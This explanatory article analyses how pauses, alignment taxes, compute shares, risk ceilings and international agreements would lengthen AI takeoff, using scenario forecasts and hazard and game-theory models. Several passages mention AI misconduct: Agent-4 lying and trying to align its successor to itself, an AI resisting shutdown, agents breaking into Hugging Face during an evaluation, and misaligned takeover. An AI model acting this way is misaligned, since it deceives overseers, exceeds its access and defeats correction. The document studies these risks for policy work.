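The agreement makes all AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. It also leaves each side able to destroy the other's compute if the agreement fails, which Larsen and colleagues call "mutually assured compute destruction". Larsen told Axios that development would take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

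Life in the scenario still changes very fast. The economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an account of an interview with Kokotajlo.

The halt at TED-AI is a triggered pause, and its five-year length is a guess about how long alignment will take. The pause could continue indefinitely if nobody solves alignment. Its effect on a takeoff forecast depends on the endpoint. Because the pause starts at TED-AI, it adds nothing to a takeoff measured from AC to TED-AI, but it accounts for half of the ten-year delay to superintelligence.

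The slow build-up before 2035 works more like a tax, because the agreement bans rapid progress driven by automated AI research. Suppose AI is roughly at AC when this stage begins and takes five years to reach TED-AI. Under the reference equation, removing all research feedback would stretch the takeoff to only 30 months. A regulator could get to 60 months in at least two ways:

- Compute keeps doubling every six months, but rules hold research to about 15 percent of the speed it would otherwise have.
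- Research is free of other limits, but compute doubles only every three years.

The dates would be the same, but after five years the world would have about 1,000 times as much compute under the first rule and only about three times as much under the second. If the agreement then collapsed, developers could race much faster under the first rule.

Put in terms of the three mechanisms, the two slowdowns look like this:

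| Mechanism | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | *AI 2040*, Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A month to train a safer replacement | Time to establish that each step up is safe |
| Alignment tax | A weaker research model, and more compute for alignment | Limits on automated AI research |
| Triggered pause | Withdrawal of Agent-4 on evidence of misalignment | A halt at TED-AI until confidence in alignment is very high |

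### Risk under the other plans

*AI 2040* compares Plan A with four alternatives. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* summarises Plan B as sabotaging China's AI, Plan C as spending some of the US lead on safety, Plan D as racing at full speed, and Plan S as halting indefinitely. Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current race conditions, according to 80,000 Hours' interview summary.

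Lifland, another co-author, ranks Plan A first and Plan S second, with the other three well behind. His main worry about a long halt is that the international agreement might not last. He thinks there is a roughly 35 to 40 percent chance that it dissolves or is badly weakened within five years. If it failed after three years, Plan A would already have produced three years of safety research by increasingly capable AI systems, while a halt would have produced much less. If the agreement were very unlikely to fail, he thinks the two plans would be close and Plan S might be better.

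These judgments concern what happens if governments choose a plan, not how likely they are to choose it. Kokotajlo has already changed his mind about how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A, according to Lawfare.

### Who decides, and how likely it is

A story can describe how people reach a decision, which a pause length alone can't. In *AI 2027*, the same evidence leads to opposite votes in the two branches, and two committee members switching sides would change the outcome. A simulation that always paused above a fixed score wouldn't capture this, because it would need a probability that officials act on the evidence. The story also suggests two thresholds, since circumstantial evidence and public anger are enough to restrict Agent-4, but OpenBrain shuts it down only after catching it lying.

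Neither story gives the probability of its slowdown, and a 6–4 vote does not mean a 60 percent chance. The probability can matter more than the length. Giving the *AI 2027* slowdown a 50 percent chance would push a forecaster's average date for superintelligence two months later. Giving Plan A a 5 percent chance would push it six months later.

A single story also can't show how the result changes with the length of the slowdown. If Safer-2 had taken until April 2028 instead of January, OpenBrain might have lost its lead for good, or the extra compute might still have saved that lead. A simulation could vary that date and leave everything else unchanged.

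The four months are a poor estimate of a typical slowdown because of how Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the endings. They first wrote the race ending as the most plausible continuation, then went back to the same point and looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control. The second ending therefore describes a slowdown that works, and many others of the same length might fail.

### Lucky breaks and other objections

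Kokotajlo and colleagues largely accept the charge that their slowdown ending depends on luck. They describe it as muddling through with the help of luck, intense alignment work and good people winning power struggles, and they acknowledge that it makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. They also think it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4. They wrote the ending to show a more hopeful way for events to turn out, not as a plan. They note that many people, including Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something similar, and invite them to publish their own scenarios.

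Steven Veld's alternative scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), questions whether OpenBrain could shut Agent-4 down so easily. It also gives OpenBrain two strong US competitors, each only a month behind. The difficulty of shutting Agent-4 down means that a modelled pause rule can trigger correctly and still fail because the AI resists.

A reader of the group's announcement objected that Plan A assumes US leaders will, by 2028, have accepted the idea of a race to superintelligence. The reader also thought the scenario overlooks a government takeover of the AI companies, which they considered a likely response because the legal powers exist and the companies are unpopular.

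Others doubt that controlling large data centres would be enough. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter expected researchers to discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to restrict the sharing of AI research, almost the opposite of Plan A's openness. Defenders of the plan replied that it tries to slow progress in algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one reply to a similar worry about secret projects was that sudden breakthroughs needing far less compute than frontier systems have been rare.

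Another commenter would rely mainly on compute limits and let algorithms improve, hoping to gain 15 to 30 years. This is closer to the second of the two rules above. If the agreement collapsed, developers would have far fewer chips to race with, but better algorithms would let them do more with each chip.

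## What simulations of pacing rules find

A simulation can apply several rules to the same takeoff and compare the results, while a story follows one slowdown. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project ran its forecasting model with some of the rules it proposes for US developers. Gan later compared similar rules by how long they delay TED-AI and how much they change the risk of catastrophe.

### Four proposals for US developers

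In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project proposes four rules, starting with the easiest to set up:

1. A temporary pause. Developers stop improving their models and spend all their compute on serving outside customers.
2. Minimum compute shares. Customers get at least 70 percent of compute and published safety research at least 25 percent, which leaves 5 percent for capability research.
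3. A minimum model age. Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research.
4. A monthly risk limit. Outside assessors estimate each company's risk, which must stay below, for example, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month.

The group sees the pause as a stopgap. It would replace the pause with either the compute shares or the age rule, but not both, and move to the risk limit once competent assessors exist. The group thinks a well-run risk limit would be best because it would slow development only where that makes people safer. A company that caught its model trying to align the next model to itself could withdraw the model and fix the problem, but a fixed compute share would not encourage it to do so. The group admits that its example limit is enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic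 failure per flight hour.

The 1 percent comes from an illustrative example in which a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent risk of irreversible AI takeover. Regulation could cut the risk to about 40 percent while the US stayed ahead of China. With three leading companies, the group calculates an average risk of roughly 1 percent per company per month. That average matches a takeoff of about 18 months, but if regulation stretched the takeoff to 30 months, the same 40 percent would average just under 0.6 percent per company per month.

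The group simulated the compute shares and the age rule with the latest version of the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median inputs. In the main run, the compute shares take effect at AC. Under the group's assumed spillover from safety research, this run also represents a rule that reserves 90 percent of compute for customers. The group published the resulting dates only as charts. For comparison, the reference equation gives a takeoff of 28.3 months under the compute shares and 25.6 months under the age rule.

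Other runs vary when the compute shares take effect. Starting before AC delays AC itself and lengthens takeoff by less.

### Gan's model of danger

Gan uses the reference equation for capability and adds equations for safety knowledge and risk. Risk is modeled as a hazard rate, the monthly chance of catastrophe given that none has happened yet. The hazard adds up over time, and a total of H gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent probability corresponds to a total of 1.386, and 40 percent to 0.511.

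Danger has two sources in the model. Operating a model of a given capability creates some danger every month, because the model gets more chances to act against its developers. Advancing to a stronger model creates danger because nobody yet knows its properties. *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, calls these state risk and step risk, as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes. Without any safety knowledge, the total over a takeoff without pauses is:

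H = ∫ h(F) / (dF/dt) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

The first integral is the danger of operating models, h, multiplied by the time spent at each capability level. The second is the danger of advancing, k, which depends only on how far capability rises. Slowing down therefore increases the first integral and leaves the second unchanged, so it makes people safer only if safety research done in the extra time reduces both.

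In Gan's scenario, each source accounts for half of the danger at full speed. Three quarters of the total danger comes in the upper half of the capability scale, which a full-speed developer covers in three months. The hazard rises from 0.0047 a month at AC to 1.20 a month at TED-AI. A month at that final rate would carry about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

The productivity of safety research comes from the AI Futures Project's 40 percent figure. Gan represents the group's regulation as a 12-month pause at AC, with compute standing still and safety research keeping its usual share. He then asks how productive safety research must be for the pause to cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent:

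- The year of waiting adds 0.018 to the total hazard, since an AC is not very dangerous in this scenario.
- The remaining takeoff must then contribute 0.493 instead of 1.386, or 36 percent as much.
- Safety research must therefore remove 8.3 percent of all later danger each month.

This is a large simplification. The AI Futures Project described outside assessors, safer ways of building AI and the withdrawal of misaligned models, not a year's pause. Gan attributes the whole benefit of these measures to knowledge gained in that year.

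### When each rule adds its time

To compare the rules, Gan adjusts each so that it delays no capability level by more than 12 months. The compute-share rule gives 7.7 percent of compute to capability research and 25 percent to safety. The model-age rule requires 21 months instead of nine. The pause begins 1.5 months after AC and moves research compute to safety. The risk ceiling is again 0.0492 a month for all three companies combined.

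Under the reference equation and Gan's risk functions, a developer reaches these capability levels in the following months:

| Rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | TED-AI | Months in the upper half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 11.0 | 15.1 | 18.0 | 2.9 |
| Pause with safety research | 18.9 | 21.6 | 23.6 | 2.1 |
| Minimum compute shares | 20.5 | 26.2 | 30.0 | 3.8 |
| Minimum model age | 15.5 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 7.5 |
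| Risk ceiling | 11.0 | 16.6 | 30.0 | 13.4 |

Three of the rules delay TED-AI by exactly a year, but the delay comes at very different points on the capability scale. The compute-share rule has already added 9.5 months a quarter of the way up. The risk ceiling has added nothing by then and less than two months by halfway, so more than ten months of its delay come in the upper half of the scale. The model-age rule falls between them. If extra time is more valuable when AI is more capable, as the AI Futures Project believes, the risk ceiling should do best of the three.

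### What a year of delay does to the risk

Gan finds nearly the opposite. The table gives the probability of catastrophe under each rule for three levels of safety-research productivity, one of them the level fitted to the 40 percent figure. Gan rescales the danger so that a full-speed takeoff always carries a 75 percent risk:

| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter of it | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
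| Full speed | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Minimum compute shares | 16% | 60% | 80% |
| Pause with safety research | 20% | 54% | 70% |
| Extra safety research with customers' compute | 46% | 68% | 75% |
| Pause with all compute for customers | 63% | 69% | 71% |
| Risk ceiling | 65% | over 99% | TED-AI never reached |
| Minimum model age | 68% | 87% | 92% |

Each rule still uses a year of delay in the first two columns, except extra safety research, which uses none. The last column uses the same settings as the first. Under the ceiling, a developer whose safety research had no effect would keep slowing down forever as the danger of operating its models approached the limit.

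The compute shares do well because they quintuple safety research from AC onwards. By TED-AI, safety knowledge has halved the danger about six times, compared with just over twice at full speed. The ceiling has no effect until month 13, so the developer starts its extra safety research late. It then spends 17 months at the limit of 0.0492 a month. Those months alone add 0.83 to the total hazard, which corresponds to a 56 percent chance of catastrophe. A monthly limit can therefore permit a high total risk if a developer stays at it for long enough.

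This result is weaker evidence against risk limits than it seems. The AI Futures Project hopes that a limit would push companies towards safer designs, better monitoring and stronger internal controls. Gan includes none of these. The result also depends heavily on the assumed productivity of safety research. If that productivity is 1.5 times the fitted value, a ceiling that uses a year of delay cuts the risk by 60 points instead of 10. If it starts at the fitted value and triples by TED-AI, the ceiling cuts the risk by 65 points, slightly more than the compute shares do.

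Under all ten sets of assumptions about safety research and later danger, the compute shares lower the risk by 15 to 71 points, and the pause with safety research lowers it by 21 to 68. The ceiling can lower the risk by as much as 74 points or raise it by as much as 24, depending on the assumptions, and the model-age rule can lower it by as much as 36 or raise it by as much as 12. A regulator who knows little about safety research has good reason to prefer a rule that starts extra safety work early, even if a late delay might turn out better.

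### When slowing down raises the risk

If safety research achieves nothing, the compute shares raise the risk by 5 points and the model-age rule by 17. Both give dangerous models more time to cause a catastrophe. The model-age rule does more harm because more of the time it adds comes late, when the models are most dangerous. The risk also rises if research is very weak. At a hundredth of the fitted productivity, the compute shares raise it by almost 5 points.

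Even then, an early pause lowers the risk. A 12-month pause at AC adds 0.028 to the total hazard while the developer waits, but the developer then has extra compute and passes through the dangerous levels faster, which avoids 0.201 of hazard. The probability of catastrophe falls by almost 5 percentage points. The two effects cancel if the pause starts at month 12.8, and a pause that starts at month 15 raises the probability by about 8 percentage points.

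This benefit depends on the questionable assumption that a given gain in capability is equally dangerous however quickly it happens. Many people worry that a pause would end in a sudden jump in capability once developers can use the compute that has built up. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists such a jump among the ways a pause could backfire. If rapid gains are more dangerous than slow ones, the added danger from faster progress after a pause could outweigh the benefit of the time saved.

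### Learning first, then following the original path

In Gan's safest plan, the developer pauses for the first 12 months after AC and puts all its compute into safety research. It then repeats the full-speed path exactly a year late, which takes only an eighth of its compute, and puts the rest into safety research.

At the fitted productivity, this plan leaves a 2 percent risk of catastrophe. A developer that waits until month 13 to slow down faces a 65 percent risk, even though it complies with the same ceiling and also delays TED-AI by a year. The difference comes entirely from how the two developers comply, so a regulator might do better to require early safety research as well as a risk limit.

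Gan also works out how productive safety research must be for any plan to keep both the ceiling and the one-year deadline:

1. Without safety knowledge, operating the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Getting down to the limit takes about 5.8 halvings.
2. With all compute in safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
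3. The deadline allows 30 months. Safety research must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or 57 percent, as productive as the fitted value.

Below 57 percent, no plan can meet both guarantees. Learning first works at 69 percent and above, where it leaves an 8 percent risk. Between those values, Gan gives neither a working plan nor a proof that none exists.

Under this plan, customers get no AI services until TED-AI arrives at month 30. They lose 13 percent of the value of those services over five years and all of it over the first two. At the fitted productivity, a developer could instead learn for 7.5 months and serve customers afterwards. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of the value over five years, but the risk would be 8 percent instead of 2 percent.

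The plan also assumes that early lessons still apply to much stronger models. If half of safety knowledge becomes useless between AC and TED-AI, learning first keeps both promises only if research productivity is slightly higher than the fitted value.

### Whether early or late months are worth more

Gan measures the value of a short pause by the hazard it removes:

value of a month = m × A − w

The value of pausing for a month is mA − w, where m is the monthly gain in safety knowledge, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly danger of continuing to run the current model. At AC, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. Later in takeoff, w rises and A falls. The value turns negative at month 15.9 if safety research keeps its usual share of compute, or at month 16.7 if the pause moves research compute to safety.

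The AI Futures Project prefers late months partly because safety researchers can do more with stronger AI. Amodei has made the related argument that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

Bostrom also favours a late pause, after AGI exists but before its developers deploy it. He expects a burst of safety progress then, because researchers can examine the real system and use it to help them. He expects the fastest progress to last weeks to months, followed by about a year of somewhat slower gains. For many levels of initial risk, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. The strategy, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", can sometimes mean reaching AGI sooner than developers otherwise would.

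Unlike Gan, Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, who may die of disease or old age while they wait for superintelligence. In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so launching immediately raises life expectancy unless the chance of annihilation exceeds about 97 percent. Someone who mainly wants to avoid human extinction would accept much longer delays. A regulator with that goal therefore has little reason to follow the advice to move quickly towards AGI, but the argument about faster safety progress still applies.

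The two models also differ on how dangerous it is to wait with a powerful system. In Bostrom's, an AI catastrophe can happen only at launch, so a developer can study an undeployed AGI without that risk. In Gan's, a late pause is risky because the strongest AI systems are dangerous whenever they run. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, not after a public release, which supports Gan's assumption. But a developer could reduce the danger by running a paused system only in tightly controlled tests.

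Gan tests the case for waiting by comparing 12-month pauses that begin at different times. Each moves research compute to safety, and the developer then repeats the rest of its original path:

| Productivity of safety research at TED-AI | Knowledge that still applies at TED-AI | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at AC | Risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at AC | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
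| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at AC | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only if stronger AI makes research more productive and early lessons also fade. Even then, month 9.2 comes less than a fifth of the way up the capability scale, much earlier than Bostrom's pause would begin. But in Gan's model, stronger AI can make capability research ten times as productive but safety research at most three times as productive. People who expect AI to speed up both kinds of research equally could reasonably want a later pause than the table suggests.

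A pause can also start too late to help. If it begins after the developer has exceeded a monthly limit, no later discovery can undo that exposure. Nobody has measured how much stronger AI speeds up safety research, and a regulator who waits for that speedup may pause too late. On current evidence, it is safer to start the extra safety research early and keep the option of slowing down again later.

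In August, members of the AI Futures Project disagreed about whether aggressive pacing should begin before AC. On 1 December, Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the group now wants to pause AI research as soon as possible. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping safety researchers, and that stopping now would show China that the US is serious about an agreement. He does not argue that early research months are more productive.

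### Judgments, compliance and compute

The most important inputs are guesses. Gan notes that Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, put the risk of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and that the medians in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent. Using those figures instead of 75 percent doesn't change how productive safety research must be, as long as the ceiling falls in proportion to the risk.

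The results depend more on the 40 percent guess than on the length of the takeoff. If the AI Futures Project had estimated that regulation would cut the risk only to 60 percent, Gan's method would imply that safety research is less than half as productive, and no plan could meet both the 0.0492 ceiling and the one-year deadline. With a full-speed takeoff of 36 months, learning first is still best if safety knowledge lasts, and the compute shares and model-age rule still raise the risk if safety research does nothing.

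Gan's model also assumes that developers obey the rules, and readers of the AI Futures Project's proposal doubted that they would. One pointed out that METR's employee-level access to Anthropic is voluntary, so a company could withdraw such access once an audit threatened to restrict training. Another thought the model-age rule would be hard to apply because regulators would have to decide when training ends. If developers keep improving an "old" model, the rule adds less delay than the simulations predict.

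Compute grows at the same rate under every rule in Gan's model. In reality, a developer limited to a small research share might buy more chips to regain speed, or fewer if slower progress discouraged investors. Either response would change the length of the takeoff, and buying fewer chips would also weaken any plan that relies on compute growth to catch up after a pause.

The simulations also assume that a rule takes effect on time. One reader estimated that a new US law would take four to six years to become an enforceable rule, while another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. If the slower estimate is right, an 18-month takeoff that began in mid-2028 would end before the rule took effect.

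## How rivals change the effect of one developer's delay

A headline takeoff forecast usually tracks the most capable AI, whoever built it. If the leading developer stops, that pause adds delay only until a rival reaches the same capability. After that, the rival's progress determines when TED-AI arrives, unless the leader restarts and overtakes the rival.

### The frontier as a maximum

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, define the frontier as the higher of two firms' capabilities. With more developers it becomes:

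frontier(t) = max[F₁(t), F₂(t), F₃(t), …]

Suppose a follower repeats the leader's full-speed path six months late, whatever the leader does. It reaches TED-AI at month 24. The table combines this with the leader's own dates after a 12-month stop:

| Start of the leader's stop | Leader reaches TED-AI | Follower reaches TED-AI | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| At AC | 23.2 months | 24.0 months | 5.2 months |
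| Month 10 | 26.5 months | 24.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Month 15 | 28.6 months | 24.0 months | 6.0 months |

A pause by the leader can delay the arrival of TED-AI by at most six months, however long the pause lasts. An alignment tax has the same limit. Cutting the leader's research share from 50 to 7.7 percent delays its own arrival at TED-AI to month 30, but a rival still gets there at month 24.

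In the first row, the leader reaches TED-AI first, but the follower has the stronger AI from month 6 to about month 21. A forecaster who looked only at the date of TED-AI would miss those 15 months.

### Why followers slow down too

Real followers depend partly on the leader. They train models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation), use algorithms the leader discovered, and sometimes steal from it, so they soon have less to copy when the leader stops.

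The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months, but expects that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. Epoch AI has measured an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a performance gap of 2.7 percent. These figures needn't conflict, since a small difference in scores can take months to close.

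In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan gives the follower its own equation. With his values, it is:

dF_B/dt = a × 2^(t/12) × 10^(F_B) + δ × (F − F_B)

F_B is the follower's capability. The first term is the follower's own research, which at the same date and capability runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed. The second is diffusion, which closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and stops if the follower gets ahead. At the start, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. If the leader halts, diffusion fades as the gap narrows, so a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up.

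Nobody has measured the 81 percent. Gan used the AI Futures Project's judgments to choose values that reproduce a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up. In a simpler version with steady speeds, the same catch-up time implies 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead.

The fitted follower is also very weak on its own. Its research equals what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce, whereas Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that China has about a tenth of America's compute. The next table shows what happens if the leader stops at AC and never restarts, for followers that all begin six months behind:

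| Follower | Draws level with the leader | Reaches TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's follower | Month 12 | Month 48 |
| A tenth of the leader's compute, with some diffusion | Month 8.5 | About month 35 |
| Half the leader's compute, no diffusion | Month 6 | Month 24 |
| Equal compute, no diffusion | Month 4.4 | Month 20 |

The second row assumes that the follower uses its compute as efficiently as the leader. A permanent halt by the leader could therefore add 2 to 30 months to the headline forecast, depending mostly on how well the follower can do research alone.

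A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead with very little research, because a follower can't pass it by copying alone. In Gan's model, the leader stays ahead if it uses 0.86 percent of its compute for research, but at 0.5 percent the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

Better security would also give the leader more time. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens Gan's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. The AI Futures Project points out that US companies can't yet keep out state hackers, so racing ahead could give China stronger models. Slowing down while improving security might leave the US with a larger lead once AI is superhuman.

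### How competition among companies sets the pace

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, model a race in which each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is:

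1 − μ/(e × n)

Here n is the number of teams, μ is the highest capability a team can have, and e is the enmity between teams, which is 1 if a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The formula holds when μ is less than e × n. With μ and e both at 1, the risk is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five.

If the teams know everyone's capability, those figures rise to 67 and 83 percent. The winner then takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows, which is very little when the lead is small. But the teams choose only once and the model doesn't represent time, so it can't show how much longer a takeoff would last if they competed less.

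Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds the dates. Each company picks a constant research share. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, while a catastrophe caused by any company ruins them all. A company accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the industry's total hazard by at least:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. For three companies, the total is about 8.3 percentage points, 7.5 of which come from the contest for the prize. If the companies followed a common rule chosen to maximize their joint value, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25 points.

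| Situation | Research share | Takeoff duration |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five competing companies | 95% | 14.6 months |
| Three competing companies | 50% | 18 months |
| Two competing companies | 11% | 27.7 months |
| Three companies, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months |

The 18-month figure is an input, because Gan sets κ so that three companies choose a 50 percent research share. The 69-month figure depends on his assumption that a full-speed takeoff carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If that risk is 25 percent, the common rule allows 0.72 percent for research, and the takeoff lasts about 48 months. The rule also leaves out foreign rivals. With a research share of 0.06 percent, Gan's foreign follower would overtake after about 13.6 months.

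One company acting alone achieves far less. If only one adopts the 0.06 percent share, its two rivals cut their shares only from 50 to 35 percent. Under the constant-tax formula, the restrained company would need 69 months to reach TED-AI, but its rivals would get there at about month 20, so the frontier would be delayed by only two months.

Some safety rules could shorten takeoff. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, waiting reduces risk by less, so the companies raise their research share to 75 percent. That implies a takeoff of just under 16 months, although the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. Gan expects it to leave the pace of the race unchanged because it covers audits and controls but not speed.

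Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful about companies restraining themselves. In their model, two firms watch each other and adjust their speed continuously, and danger depends on how far the frontier is above a steadily rising safety threshold. Both firms race if the danger is low, racing is no longer an equilibrium if it is high, and either outcome is possible in between. Under their pacing strategy, a leader waits until safety or its rival catches up, and when both firms are at the threshold, they advance only as fast as safety does. The length of takeoff would then depend on safety research instead of compute.

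They also find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict the 2013 result that information is dangerous, but that result comes from a model in which teams can't respond to each other. AI companies can, so the 2013 result is a weak argument against disclosure.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence from human participants. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. A leader's caution might therefore encourage caution in its rivals, but least in those that are behind.

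### How long a joint pause can last

If every country that could take the lead pauses, the frontier stops advancing for as long as they all comply. Under Plan A, the US and China would pause for five years. *Agreements Have a Clock* is about whether they would keep complying.

The capability gap between the two countries stays fixed during the pause, but their compute keeps growing, so a country that secretly restarts later does so with more chips. In Gan's model, the follower would need 12 months to catch the leader if it cheated on the first day, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year and 5.7 months if it cheated after two years. The later the cheating starts, the less time the other country has to detect it and respond.

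Gan then asks whether monitoring is worthwhile. If inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, the chance that they discover it within the response time of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). With his values for what each country gains and loses, a 32 percent chance is just enough to deter cheating, so m must be at least 0.383/w. Neither country finds a rate above 0.0556 worthwhile. Cooperation therefore fails once w drops below 6.9 months, which happens at month 18.9 of the pause.

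| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cooperation never starts |

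Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and so more valuable. Freezing compute as well as capability would keep the response time from shrinking.

If the countries paused at AC for 18.9 months and then resumed full speed, the leader would reach TED-AI at month 27.2. With a pause of 25.5 months, it would reach TED-AI at month 31.6.

These dates are much less reliable than the mechanism behind them. Gan invented the figures for national gains and losses. When he replaces his assumed risks with those from his own takeoff scenario, racing is at first so dangerous that the leader would not restart even if the follower cheated, and cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. He also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is decisive. Yet in his simulation, a leader that waits out a 36-month pause while the follower cheats still reaches TED-AI first, at month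 39.6. If only reaching TED-AI first mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat.

### Does delay hand over the lead?

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, takes seriously the worry that restraint by democracies could help authoritarian states gain lasting dominance. A leader can use its lead to work on safety, but once the lead is gone it must speed up or drop out of the race. Chip controls don't fully solve this, because algorithms keep improving. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a rival with a tenth of the compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years.

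Gan's results also support this side. If the leader and a foreign follower both race, the risk of catastrophe from either country is 80 percent. A monthly risk ceiling on the leader raises it to 97 percent, and a minimum model age raises it to 87 percent, because both rules slow the leader late, when the follower can get close at a dangerous level of capability. But a 12-month pause at the start, with extra safety research, lowers the risk to 29 percent. This assumes that the danger ends when either country reaches TED-AI. If the follower's takeoff remains dangerous after that, the risk is 94 percent with the early pause and 99 percent in a race.

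Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the safety laws under discussion would barely reduce a compute advantage over China. He estimates that they would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training, which would turn a tenfold advantage into one of about 9.8. Under the reference equation, losing 2 percent of research compute delays TED-AI by about three days. Alexander argues that chip exports matter far more, since selling advanced chips to China could shrink the advantage to about twofold. His argument is persuasive for disclosure and testing rules, but he concedes that much stronger rules could one day matter, so it does not cover a year-long pause.

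Whether a rival would match a delay depends partly on what it expects the other side to do. Gan assumes that, without monitoring, each country does better by advancing no matter what the other does. Carlsmith thinks this may be too pessimistic. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country rushes to superintelligence, 60 percent if only the rival does, and 10 percent if neither does. Rushing therefore lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if the rival rushes, but raises it by 40 if the rival holds back. Each side would then prefer to wait as long as it trusted the other to wait, but if each assumed the other would rush, both could end up rushing. A government that doesn't believe in the danger would rush anyway.

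The AI Futures Project hopes that China would follow a US slowdown for the sake of its own safety, but the group's proposal doesn't depend on that. The US could speed up again if China got too close. The group thinks an international agreement could provide far more time, potentially decades, than a slowdown by the US alone.

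## How far the additions move a headline takeoff duration

A single takeoff could include an alignment tax, a wait before the developer uses new models, and a pause. The table shows how many months each measure adds to a full-speed takeoff, alone or in combination. The figures are worked examples from the reference equation, not published forecasts, and they assume that no rival overtakes the developer.

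| Measure | Added to an 18-month takeoff | Added to a 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent tax on research compute | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Half the research compute | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| 3-month pause at month 15 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 12-month pause at AC | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| 12-month pause at month 10 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| 12-month pause at month 10, with the 20 percent tax | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| 9-month internal-use lag | 7.6 | 7.3 |

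In the 36-month column, the two later pauses start at months 32 and 24, when the developer reaches the capability levels at which they start in the 18-month column. The tax rows assume that the compute is taken from capability research. If it were taken from customers instead, the capability dates would stay the same, as Gan found.

Together, the tax and the pause at month 10 add 9.3 months, slightly less than the 9.7-month sum of their separate effects. This is because the developer has more compute after the pause, so making up for the tax takes only 0.8 months if takeoff ends at month 26, compared with 1.3 months at the end of an 18-month takeoff. The 9.3-month figure applies if the pause starts on a fixed date. If a capability threshold triggers the pause instead, the taxed developer reaches that threshold almost a month later, and the two measures add 9.6 months.

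Other pairs overlap less. Together, halving research compute and imposing a nine-month lag add about 11.7 months, the same as the sum of their separate effects. Lifland and Romeo Dean would ideally use both, because a cap on research compute slows progress immediately while a lag has more lasting benefits (elifland and romeo, 2026, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*). If they had to choose, they would lean slightly towards the cap.

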